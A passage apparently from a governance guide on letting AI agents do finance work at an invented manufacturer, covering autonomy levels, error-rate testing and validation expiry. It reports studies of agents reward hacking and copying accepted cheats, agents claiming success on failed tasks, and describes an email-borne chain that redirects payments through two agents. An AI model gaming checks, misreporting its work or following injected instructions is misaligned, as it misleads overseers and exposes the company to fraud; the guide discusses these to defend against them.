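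Northmere therefore uses the scores to start the discussion and four questions to decide the level. It first removes any access the task does not need, then asks the questions in order until one decides the level.

1. Would the action change where later payments go, or what an agent is allowed to do? If so, prohibit it.
2. Does the result depend on a judgement that nobody can check against a document before the company publishes its accounts? If so, the agent only drafts.
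3. Would money leave the company, or would an outsider rely on the action, before anyone could undo it? If so, require sign-off.
4. Would a later document or a separate record expose a mistake? If so, the agent may act alone within limits. If not, it may act alone with after-the-fact review.

The answers are proposals, and the answer to the last question can only be a recommendation because Northmere's general statement requires a clause from the board before any agent acts without sign-off.

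**Routine accrual.** The agent may act alone within limits because any error in its estimate of December's electricity cost will show up when the bill arrives in January, before Northmere publishes its annual results.

In **bank reconciliation**, the agent may act alone if its work is reviewed afterwards. It matches the entries and lists any differences, but it cannot post anything to remove them. The bank statement is a separate record, but only the agent compares it with the ledger, so a bad match may go unnoticed without a review.

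**Supplier payment.** The agent can assemble the payment run without approval, because no money moves at that stage, but a person must approve its release. The same rule applies to the rent script, which has paid the landlord without sign-off for ten years. Northmere must either require a person to approve the rent or ask the board for an exception. The board could reasonably grant one, since the payee and the amount rarely change.

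**Change of supplier bank details.** A fraudster posing as Northmere's foundry writes to ask for payment into a new bank account. Making the change moves no money and looks like clerical work. But the next payment for castings the foundry really delivered will go to the fraudster, and the invoice will pass the three-way match. Northmere therefore prohibits agents from changing these details. An employee checks the request by phoning the foundry on a number already on file, then makes the change by hand.

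**Revenue estimate.** Northmere sold $40 million of tools this quarter to shops that may return what they don't sell. It has to estimate the returns and leave them out of revenue. Raising the estimate from 4 percent to 6 percent would lower revenue by $800,000, and the actual returns will arrive only after the results are public. The agent may analyse past returns and draft a figure, but the controller decides on the estimate and enters it herself.

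### When raters disagree

Another careful team could sort the five processes differently, and bank reconciliation is probably the most debatable. One rater might say the agent should act alone within limits because the work moves no money and anyone can undo a bad match. Another might reply that reconciliation is how Northmere finds mistakes in everything else. If the agent matches a duplicate payment to the wrong invoice, the duplicate could stay hidden for months.

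The two raters can settle this by each describing a particular failure and saying what would reveal it, and when. The first rater has no good explanation of how the duplicate payment would be found. Checking a weekly sample would at least give a person a chance of finding it, so the second rater has the better case.

Raters can resolve other disagreements by dividing the action. For example, "recurring accruals" could include both the electricity bill and the annual staff bonus. The bonus recurs every year, but it depends on the directors' view of the company's performance. Northmere can give the bonus its own row and let the agent draft that accrual.

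Task labels can also be ambiguous. Dayos lists "access requests" among the tasks its agent handles automatically and "permission modifications" among those it never handles. In a finance department, a request for access to the payment system could fit either label. A rater should ask what the employee will be able to do after the agent grants the request.

Northmere loses little by prohibiting agents from handling changes of bank details. It would be reasonable to let an agent fill in the form and leave the phone call and final decision to a person, but this would save only a few minutes per change, and a neatly completed form might persuade a busy clerk that somebody had already checked the request.

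If the raters still disagree, the stricter level should apply until the agent's test results justify relaxing it. The inventory should record both views, because the next rater may otherwise assume that the choice was obvious.

### How the sorting fails

The inventory covers only software that somebody has reported. An accountant might paste a list of customers' debts into a chatbot on her personal account, or a supplier of accounting software might add an agent in a routine update. IMDA uses the term "agent sprawl" for agents that multiply without central management.

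Northmere can find many of the dangerous ones by listing every login that can change the ledger, the supplier records or the bank portal. Each login should belong to a known person or to software in the inventory. This list will not reveal the accountant's use of a chatbot, because she enters the results under her own name. The controller has to ask staff what they use, and they will answer more honestly if nobody is punished for what they disclose.

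Rating each agent separately can also miss what several agents can do together. Suppose one agent at Northmere summarises suppliers' emails and saves the summaries as notes on their records, but cannot pay anyone. A second agent prepares payments and checks the notes for special instructions. Neither has permission to change a supplier's bank details. A fraudster emails a new account number, the first agent copies it into the notes, and the second uses it for the next payment. The approver sees a familiar supplier and a correct amount, and may well release the payment.

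IMDA suggests finding such routes through taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. At Northmere, someone would start with everything an outsider can send, such as emails and invoices, and follow it from agent to agent until it reaches the ledger or the bank. The company should then rate the whole chain as if it were one agent. The chain in this example can redirect payments, so Northmere should prohibit it and stop the payment agent from reading the notes.

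According to the Financial Stability Board, some banks certify an agent once, within defined boundaries, and reuse it in several processes. This saves work, but certifying each agent separately would not have revealed the route from the email to the payment. IMDA adds that the combined behaviour of several interacting agents can be impossible to predict from tests of each one.

A rating can also become outdated as people find new uses for an agent. Northmere's reconciliation agent might do well for six months but leave the accountants with many small differences, mostly bank fees. Somebody lets it post the fees to save time, and a few months later it is posting exchange-rate differences as well. Each change is sensible, but an agent meant to check the ledger is now writing to it, and it can remove a difference by posting an entry instead of reporting the difference.

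The Financial Stability Board notes that institutions often start with less critical operations and expand as they become more comfortable. It therefore describes reassessing materiality at regular intervals and at milestones, such as a decision to extend a use to critical operations, and repeating risk assessments after events such as incidents or a decline in performance. A finance department should also reassess an agent whenever it is given a new tool, a new permission or a new kind of entry to post, because the old rating should not cover the new work. The agent can continue the work the board approved while the raters assess the new work.

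The rating method needs occasional updates. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version of the framework in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026). By May, IMDA had added system complexity and the use of third-party agents to its risk factors. A company that copied the January list would not have been prompted to consider either factor, and both matter to Northmere if it buys two agents from one vendor and connects them.

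## Testing how often the AI gets financial work wrong

Northmere's finance team has proposed letting its agent post routine accruals on its own, within limits. Whether $20,000 per entry is a sensible limit depends on how often the agent is wrong. The company has to measure that error rate itself, because no published benchmark used Northmere's suppliers, accounts and posting rules. The safest way is a parallel run, in which the agent prepares a quarter's entries without posting them while the accountants keep posting their own.

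### Defining an error

An accrual is an estimate, so a small difference from the final bill does not make it wrong. If the agent records $12,000 for December's electricity and the bill comes to $12,140, accountants would not call that a mistake. Northmere should write down its definition of an error before the test, since people who have already seen the results may be tempted to define errors too leniently.

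A company might count an entry as wrong if it is in the wrong account or period, duplicates another entry or has no supporting document. It might also count an entry as wrong if the amount differs by more than 5 percent or $500, whichever is larger, from what an accountant would have recorded with the same information. Limiting the comparison to the same information means the agent isn't marked wrong for missing a price rise that nobody knew about in December.

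Missing entries don't appear in a list of the entries the agent made, so testers have to start from purchase orders and delivery records and check whether each one that needed an accrual got one.

Some errors also cost more than others. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) had AI agents audit the tax filings of synthetic Brazilian companies and put a price on each mistake. A missed defect cost the expected fine or unpaid tax, while a false alarm cost 250 reais of a person's time. Adding an agent to a strong rules-based program caught 9 more real defects but raised 123 more false alarms. The combination was slightly cheaper on average, but it cost more than the rules alone in 45 of the 54 companies where the two differed.

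They describe these results as exploratory, and auditing a tax return is different from posting an accrual. But the comparison is worth copying. If a simple script can estimate the electricity bill as accurately as the agent, Northmere doesn't need an agent for that estimate.

### Choosing and labelling the entries

A random number generator should pick the test entries from everything the agent would handle, including awkward year-end entries. A controller who is asked for "typical" entries will tend to leave those out. The test should also exclude any entry the team used to set up the agent.

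A random sample of real entries may contain few traps, so Northmere also needs some invented cases. The benchmark *FinBalance* (2026) gives a model documents for a made-up business, including plausible ones that should not affect the books. The model has to produce journal entries, cite the supporting documents and flag any inconsistency. The benchmark fixes the accounting policies in advance, so each case has one right answer. Northmere could build a few dozen similar cases around duplicate invoices and credit notes. It should report those results separately, because the error rate on invented cases depends on how many traps the testers put in.

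Two accountants then work out the correct entry for each test case without seeing the agent's answer or each other's, because someone who sees a neat answer first can easily convince themselves it is right. A third accountant settles any disagreement. Northmere can check its clerks' entries against the same answers, which would give the board a human error rate to compare with the agent's.

Experts disagree fairly often even when they have written criteria. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked 1,687 points in AI-produced accounting work, with 92.8 percent agreement. If Northmere relied on a single accountant's labels, disagreement on that scale would obscure an error rate of 1 percent. If two competent people keep disagreeing about one type of entry, it may not have a single right answer, and the agent should only draft it.

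### What a clean test proves

Suppose the accountants check 300 random entries and find no errors. The agent's true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the probability that *n* random entries are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a test of 300 entries finds no errors, the bound is just under 1 percent, and with 3,000 entries it is just under 0.1 percent. An agent that got 1 percent of its entries wrong would complete a 300-entry test without an error only about one time in twenty.

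If the test finds errors, the bound is the error rate at which the test would have only a 5 percent chance of finding that few. At low error rates, the bound is roughly a multiplier divided by *n*.

| Errors found | Multiplier | Upper bound with 300 entries | Upper bound with 3,000 entries | Entries needed for a bound of about 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 300 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1.6% | 0.16% | 475 |
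| 2 | 6.30 | 2.1% | 0.21% | 630 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.6% | 0.26% | 775 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 3.5% | 0.35% | 1,050 |

Three errors in 300 is an observed rate of 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6 percent. The board should see both figures. An agent that prepares 4,000 entries a quarter would get 40 wrong at the first rate and 104 at the second.

The team has to set the number of test entries in advance. Otherwise it could keep adding entries until the result looked acceptable. If it finds one error and corrects the posting rule, it has to test the corrected agent on new entries. It can't report the other 299 entries as a clean test, because those results came from the agent before the correction.

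If two accountants each spend five minutes labelling an entry, 300 entries take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500. The larger test would also use 75 percent of the entries the agent prepares in a quarter. Most companies of Northmere's size will therefore start with a bound of about 1 percent and tighten it later with results from after-the-fact review, provided reviewers also choose those entries at random.

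### Counting errors by value

A bound on the number of errors can hide a very large amount of money. Suppose Northmere's 4,000 quarterly entries divide as follows.

| Size of entry | Number | Average amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3,600 | $5,000 | $18 million |
| Medium | 360 | $50,000 | $18 million |
| Large | 40 | $300,000 | $12 million |

One percent of 4,000 entries is 40, and those could be the 40 large ones, worth $12 million. A random sample of 300 would probably include about three of the large entries. If the agent got one large entry in five wrong, there would be an even chance that all three were right.

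Stratifying the sample, which means testing each size band separately, deals with this. Northmere could check all 40 large entries, 150 medium ones and 300 small ones. If it found no errors, it would know that all the quarter's large entries were right. The upper bound on the error rate would be 2 percent for medium entries and 1 percent for small ones, or about $360,000 and $180,000 if the wrong entries were of average size for their band. The chance that both bounds hold is a little lower than for either alone, about 90 percent.

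Finding no errors in 40 large entries only puts the agent's error rate on next quarter's large entries below about 7 percent. That is a good reason to keep a person approving large entries even after a perfect test.

Auditors can also use monetary unit sampling, which selects individual dollars instead of entries, so a $50,000 entry is ten times as likely to be sampled as a $5,000 one. With 300 selections from $48 million, Northmere would pick one dollar in every $160,000 and would therefore include every entry of at least that size. If the sample contained no errors, Northmere would estimate total overstatement at less than about $480,000. The method is weaker at finding amounts that are too low. If the agent records a $90,000 debt as $9,000, the entry is only a tenth as likely to be selected as it would be at the correct amount.

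Northmere should also report an error rate by value. In a simple random sample, this is the total size of the errors divided by the total value of the entries tested. Three errors of $1,000 each in a sample worth $3.6 million come to 0.08 percent, while a single error of $90,000 comes to 2.5 percent. Testers should add overstatements and understatements together. If they subtract one from the other, an agent that makes large mistakes in both directions could appear almost perfect.

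### How current models perform

Published tests are still useful for deciding what to look for. In 2025 Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, released AccountingBench, which tested whether popular models could close the books of a real business using a year of its records. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* presented it as evidence that such models were unsuited to accurate accounting. The benchmark's scores are now out of date because the models have changed so much. But a test that covers a year can show how errors carry forward, which a one-month test cannot, since a wrong balance at the end of January becomes the opening balance for February.

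APEX-Accounting, released in July 2026, is larger. Mercor, which sells data for training AI, built it with the finance software company Ramp. Forty-two accounting experts wrote 160 month-end tasks across ten simulated companies, and each of nine models attempted every task eight times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4 percent of the grading criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts, and every model failed all eight attempts on 58 percent of the tasks.

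Scores have since risen a good deal. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page showed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5 percent in late November, with Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 about a point behind. The gain is hard to measure exactly because the leaderboard now uses 100 tasks and averages four attempts instead of three. But Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best models still complete only a small share of tasks fully on the first try.

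Each task has about 15 criteria, and the builders chose tasks that earlier models did badly on, so a score of 71.5 percent does not mean that 28.5 percent of ordinary journal entries would be wrong. An electricity accrual is much easier than most of these tasks. The task categories are still relevant to Northmere's plans. In the July results, schedules and accruals were the hardest category for nearly every model, and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0 percent on them.

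The types of failure are probably more useful to a tester than the scores. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures from the three best models. Most were failures of reasoning, and none came from misusing software tools. In one case, Claude Fable 5 found the right documents but treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. An accountant checking only the arithmetic would have missed it. Northmere's testers should check who authorised each entry as well as whether it adds up.

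Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* measures work closer to what an agent in a finance department does. Zapier, which sells automation software, puts an agent into a simulated company and checks the records it leaves. The agent fails a task if it fails any one check. By early December 2026, the best finance score was 65 percent, from Gemini 4 Neon. The tasks are deliberately awkward, with out-of-date rows and nearly identical customer names, but real supplier files have those problems too.

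Evidence from working accountants is more encouraging. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55 percent more clients a week, and PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that the data suggested quality improved. Those accountants worked alongside the software, so the result shows little about an agent posting entries alone. The firms had also chosen to use AI, so they may have differed from other firms to begin with. Choi and Xie planned an experiment with about 300 accountants partly to address that problem.

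### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids some of the weaknesses of benchmarks by testing models on its own employees' tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of six recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

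In an October round with older models, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) treats that score as a failed task because somebody still has to find and fix each mistake, and Epoch would reject or return the same work from an employee. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An accounting agent could make the same kind of mistake if it failed to open a folder of invoices and then reported that costs had fallen.

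None of this gives an error rate for finance. The October round's 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Posting a recurring accrual needs far less judgement than either. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks. They dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This supports Northmere's decision to start with accruals and keep revenue estimates with the controller. It also suggests a sensible threshold for handing over a task, which is that the agent's work would pass without correction if an employee had submitted it.

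### Errors that repeat

A random sample gives a fair picture of the quarter it comes from, even if that quarter's errors are bunched together, but it cannot reveal a fault that has not happened yet. Suppose a carrier redesigns its invoices about once in ten quarters. The agent's freight rule works perfectly until the redesign, and then all 400 freight entries for that quarter are wrong. On average, that is 40 wrong entries a quarter, or 1 percent of all entries.

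Another agent might make 40 scattered errors every quarter and have the same average. A 300-entry test would catch at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The same test of the freight rule would find no errors in nine quarters out of ten. Testers can look for faults like this by deliberately changing the inputs, for instance by using a new invoice layout or an unfamiliar currency. The board will also have to allow for the failure of a whole rule when it sets the dollar limits.

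Convenient samples create a similar problem. Suppose a tester takes 30 entries from each of ten suppliers because those files are easy to find. Entries from one supplier tend to be right or wrong together, so 300 of them give less information than 300 random ones. As a rough guide, the number of independent tests is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of entries per supplier and *ρ* runs from 0, if entries from the same supplier are unrelated, to 1, if they are always right or wrong together. With *m* at 30 and *ρ* at 0.5, the 300 entries are worth about 19. A clean result would then put the upper bound near 15 percent instead of 1 percent.

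A second model may not catch the first one's mistakes. If an agent gets 2 percent of entries wrong and a checking model misses 5 percent of errors in general, only 0.1 percent of entries will be wrong and uncaught, provided the agent's errors are no harder than others for the checker to catch. In Benchek and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1, which come from different companies, both posted the same kind of incorrect cost variance after taking it from the same wrong source. If Northmere wants to use one model to check another, it should measure how many of the agent's actual errors the checker catches.

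### Errors that spread between agents

Agents can also pick up bad methods by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct answer would fail. Agents had instructions not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test.

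When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the record marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

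Some agents cheated without having seen an example. When the instructions included a sentence explaining that the system accepts work that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents who saw an empty team record cheated.

Vaid then put agents in networks of 256, with one planted cheat in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating considerably, but worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. Results also differed by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

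All the tasks were programming problems, most experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them the first cheat was planted. The percentages therefore do not show how often agents would do this in a ledger, but it could happen there too. Suppose Northmere tells its reconciliation agents that the system accepts a reconciliation once the difference reaches zero. One agent with permission to post bank fees removes a $312 difference by calling it a bank fee, and the system accepts the work. The next month, another agent finds that reconciliation in the file and uses it as an example to follow.

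Northmere should therefore test its agents together, with access to the same records they will have in use, because testing each agent alone could miss the problem. Vaid also suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes checks that the agents cannot see. For a bank reconciliation, an accountant could compare a few fees with the bank's list of charges before anyone accepts the file.

### Letting the agent's confidence decide who looks

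Many accounting systems attach a confidence score to each entry they suggest. Sending only the low-scoring entries to a person would be reasonable if the scores were well calibrated, meaning that about 95 percent of the entries with a score of 95 percent were right. Northmere can check this with the entries it has already labelled.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 entries, and the agent gives 800 of them a score of at least 95 percent. The accountants find 4 errors among those 800 and 16 among the other 200. The score is clearly useful, since a person who reviewed only the 200 lower-scoring entries would see 16 of the 20 errors. But the other 4 errors would go straight into the ledger. The upper bound on the error rate for high-scoring entries is about 1.1 percent, and the board should judge the arrangement by that figure.

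The errors with high confidence scores may also be the worst ones. An agent that applies a faulty freight rule to 400 entries could well give all of them a high score, because it is following a rule.

There is little evidence on how far to trust these scores in accounting. The software that Choi and Xie studied scored its certainty about each transaction's category. According to PYMNTS, experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low, while less experienced ones sometimes accepted the suggestion anyway. The scores evidently helped some accountants decide which transactions to check, but this doesn't show that the rest needed no checking. APEX-Accounting measures accuracy and consistency but not calibration.

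An agent's report that it has finished a task is even weaker evidence. In an analysis of older models, Zapier found that agents reported success on 72 to 91 percent of the tasks they failed, depending on the model. Northmere's software should check that an entry is in the ledger, in the right account and for the right amount, whatever the agent reports.

Northmere can reasonably use a low score to send an entry to a person who would not otherwise have seen it, but it should not use a high score to skip a sign-off that a limit or trigger requires. If it chooses a cut-off, it should set it using half of its labelled entries and measure the error rate on the other half, because a cut-off usually looks better on the entries it was chosen to fit than on new ones. It will have to repeat this when the vendor changes the model, since a score of 95 percent from the new version may not mean the same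 thing.

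## Setting how recent a validation must be

A vendor's new model can invalidate an agent's past test results as well as its confidence scores. If Northmere's agent gets 300 accruals right in January, that result applies to the model, posting rules and suppliers it had then. By September the company may be relying on a test of software it no longer runs. A board can guard against this by letting the agent post entries without approval only while its validation is current. When the validation expires, the agent can still prepare entries, but a person has to approve each one again.

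### What the validation covers

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected, including its reliability and limitations. Validation of an agent should cover more than the model, because the agent's entries also depend on its prompt (the written instructions it works from), its tools, the data it reads and the company's accounting policies. If any of these changes, the agent may post a different entry for the same bill. Northmere's record of a validation might read as follows.

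> *This example is invented.* This validation covers the accruals agent running model version 4.1, with the prompt, tools and posting rules in use on 25 January 2027. It applies to recurring accruals of up to $20,000 each. An outside accounting firm checked 300 randomly selected entries and found no errors. The validation lasts until 28 July 2027, or until the agent changes or a drift alarm goes off, whichever comes first.

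The record names a specific use because a good result for accruals is not evidence that the model works for revenue estimates. The Federal Reserve likewise holds that extending a model beyond its original purpose adds risk and calls for more analysis.

It also names who did the work. US bank supervisors care more about how rigorous a validation is than about where the validator sits in the organisation, but they want objective experts with enough independence and standing to get changes made. Northmere may have no one who both understands accruals and is free of any stake in the agent's success, so it pays an outside firm, other than its external auditor, to draw the sample and sign the result. Internal audit could do the validation instead, but the Federal Reserve's guidance generally gives internal audit the job of checking whether validation is done well, so somebody else would have to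 do that check.

### Expiry by date, by event and by drift

A date is the easiest form of expiry to enforce, because the ledger software can count 180 days without relying on anyone to notice a change. But an agent that began failing on day 2 would keep its permission until day 180. The choice of 180 days is also arbitrary. A shorter period limits how long an unnoticed fault can last but requires more frequent testing.

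Expiry by event ends the permission as soon as something relevant changes.

| Change | Example at Northmere | Why the old test no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor replaces version 4.1 with 4.2 | The new version may read the same invoice differently |
| Prompt | Somebody tells the agent to use the latest bill instead of a three-month average | Most of its estimates will change |
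| Tool | The agent gains access to the contract database | It may rely on a contract that has ended |
| Data source | The freight carrier replaces its invoices with a data file | The test contained no such files |
| Accounting policy | Northmere starts treating equipment that costs less than $5,000 as an expense, where the threshold used to be $2,500 | The agent behaves as before, but its treatment of a $4,000 pump is now wrong |

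The policy change is the easiest to miss because the software stays the same. Whoever updates the accounting manual needs to know that the agent's permission depends on it.

An event rule works only if somebody reports the event, so it misses a carrier that redesigns its invoices or a vendor that changes its model without notice. The rule can also be too strict. If correcting a typing error in the prompt requires a full retest, staff may put off useful corrections or decide among themselves that a change was minor. When one posting rule changes, Northmere could suspend only the entries under that rule, provided a quick set of standard tests shows that the other nine still work. The validator should decide which changes qualify, because if the finance department decided, it would be excusing itself from the work.

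Drift is a decline in performance that shows up in the agent's results. To measure it, Northmere can compare December's accruals with the bills that arrive in January and have a person check a random sample of entries every month. The Federal Reserve calls the comparison "outcomes analysis" and describes how banks set thresholds beyond which a model may need adjusting or rebuilding.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 random entries a month, and three or more errors end the agent's permission. If the agent's error rate rose to 5 percent, this rule would have about an 88 percent chance of catching the change in the first month. But an agent with a steady error rate of 1 percent would also reach three errors in about 8 percent of months, or roughly once a year. Raising the threshold to four errors would reduce these false alarms but miss more real declines in accuracy.

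Drift measurement finds a problem only after wrong entries have reached the ledger, and it can miss a rare fault altogether. The OCC's November framework, in Morrison Foerster's summary, therefore suggests that monitoring may cover both average performance and infrequent events that could do serious harm. A lack of alerts does not necessarily mean that a system is working well. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a trade blog's advice to internal auditors, recommends asking about any threshold that has never been breached or reviewed.

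Most risk appetite statements need all three forms, and the permission should end at whichever comes first. With the redesigned freight invoices, no one at Northmere would report an event, and the expiry date might be five months away, but the monthly sample would probably contain several of the wrong entries. If the vendor announced a new model, the event rule would end the permission before the agent had made a mistake.

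### How US guidance moved away from fixed intervals

US banks took many of their validation habits from SR 11-7, guidance the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, and described a full validation at some fixed interval as generally good practice. A yearly review can be much less work than a full validation, but a cautious bank might understandably do both every year.

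The OCC began to correct this with *Bulletin 2025-26* (2025), which told community banks that the guidance did not require annual validation and that examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated if that frequency was reasonable for its risks.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The new guidance, issued as SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC, sets no standard interval between validations. Timing and frequency depend on factors such as the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and limits on data. Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs to start sooner, the agencies suggest controls such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Requiring sign-off until validation is finished would be one such limit.

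None of this applies directly to agents, because the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Its definition of a model also does not cover software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a bank's version of Northmere's rent script would fall outside the guidance too. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

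A bank therefore has to decide for itself whether to validate an agent, who should validate it, how often, and which changes require a new test. The Federal Reserve still expects a bank's risk management to determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article from June, argues that the agencies excluded these systems because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework.

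The OCC's non-binding November framework fills part of the gap. According to Morrison Foerster, some principles of model risk management may be instructive for AI, but a bank may adapt their scope, frequency and independence to the use. Relevant factors include the consequences of failure, the rate of change, reliance on models that a vendor updates continuously, and non-determinism (a system can give different answers to the same question). The OCC adds that higher-consequence uses may warrant more independent validation.

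These factors favour revalidating after specific events or measured drift rather than on fixed dates. If a vendor changes its model every six weeks, an annual validation covers the version in use for only a small part of the year. Non-determinism affects the test itself, since an agent may get an entry right once and wrong the next time. A tester can run a few dozen cases several times each to see how much the answers vary.

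In April the agencies also promised to request information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such requests seek public comment and often come before new guidance. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned on 9 July, and the agencies had apparently not issued it by early December. A bank that waits for the agencies to set a validation interval could wait a long time.

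### Britain and Canada

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) ties the frequency of model validation to risk. Banks sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity. *Model risk management*, by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, says that riskier models should get more controls and more frequent validation. The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) took effect on 17 May 2024, according to KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023), and a bank that first gets approval to use internal models after the policy's publication has 12 months to comply.

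Under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, someone independent should also reassess a model's tier whenever a bank revalidates the model. Ordinary companies could copy this step. At Northmere, the validator could check at each retest whether the agent still does only what the inventory lists. That check would have exposed the reconciliation agent that gradually began posting bank fees.

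Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes a similar approach in *Guideline E-23*, which applies to banks, insurers and trust companies from 1 May 2027. According to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*, each model's risk rating determines how often and how intensively the institution reviews and monitors it, and what limits apply to its use. Northmere's board wants a similar link between rating and limits.

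During the consultation, institutions asked how they could approve every modification to a model that learns continuously. OSFI answered that each institution should set its own criteria for when such a model has materially changed. Setting those criteria is the hard part, and OSFI's answer means institutions should do it before the model changes.

| Guidance | In effect | How often to validate |
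|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US) | April 2011 to April 2026 | Review at least yearly, with full validation at a fixed interval as good practice |
| SR 26-2 and Bulletin 2026-13 (US) | Since 17 April 2026, excluding generative and agentic AI | Depends on purpose, method and changes |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Since 17 May 2024 | Depends on the model's tier |
| E-23 (Canada) | From 1 May 2027 | Depends on the model's risk rating |

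The current texts agree that no single validation interval suits every model, so a board that writes "180 days" is making its own choice and should record why. CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent, which is true of how they treat agents but not of this point.

### When the vendor changes the model without notice

An event rule can't protect Northmere from an event that only the vendor knows about. The vendor may change its model from one day to the next and keep the same product name. Regulatory Council makes the auditor's point that an approval given before a vendor's update is not evidence of current oversight.

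Not being able to see inside the model makes validation harder but doesn't prevent it. A test of 300 accruals, for example, needs only the agent's answers. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods, but still considers it important to validate their products, monitor them and compare their results with outcomes. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists streamlined expectations for validating vendor models among the main changes from the 2011 guidance.

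Northmere's best protection is version pinning, in which the vendor keeps the agent on one named version until the customer chooses to move. However, vendors retire old versions, and a company that sells accounting software may rent the model from another company and be unable to guarantee that a version will stay available. Even with the model pinned, the vendor can still change its own prompt and tools, which can affect the agent's answers just as much.

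The contract should therefore define a change to include all of these. It could require 30 days' notice and access to the new version for testing. The vendor will probably want an exception for urgent security fixes, and Northmere should agree if it gets same-day notice. A company of Northmere's size may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, but it can at least ask before it buys, and give the agent less autonomy if the vendor refuses.

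Even a vendor that has promised notice of changes can forget to give it, so Northmere also needs its own way to detect them. Regression tests are a fixed set of cases with known answers that a company reruns to check for changes. Northmere could run 60 of them every night in a copy of the ledger. Software compares the answers, so the tests take almost no staff time once the accountants have written them. The copy must leave out the original entries, or the agent could look up the answers.

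If a new version got 5 percent of such cases wrong, 60 cases would reveal at least one error about 95 percent of the time. If it got 1 percent wrong, they would do so only about 45 percent of the time. Northmere should also look for answers that have changed but are still correct, such as a different description on an entry, because these can reveal a new model sooner. It should first run the tests for a week or two on an agent it knows has not changed, to see how many answers normally differ from one night to the next. If two of the 60 usually differ, then two differences on a later night would not suggest that the model has changed.

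Passing the regression tests should not renew the permission, because there are too few cases and a team that sees the same 60 every night will end up adjusting the agent to suit them. If the agent fails the tests, or a change is discovered in any other way, the agent should return to sign-off at once. The ledger software should make the switch automatically, since a controller who is closing the books has good reason to wait until the close is over.

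If the vendor still offers the old version, Northmere can go back to it. The earlier validation then applies again, as long as its 180 days have not run out and nothing else has changed.

### One year at Northmere

Northmere's board replaces the "six months" in its clause with 180 days, because software can count days without ambiguity. The permission also lapses after any change to the model, and each renewal requires a test of 300 new entries. The calendar below uses these invented assumptions.

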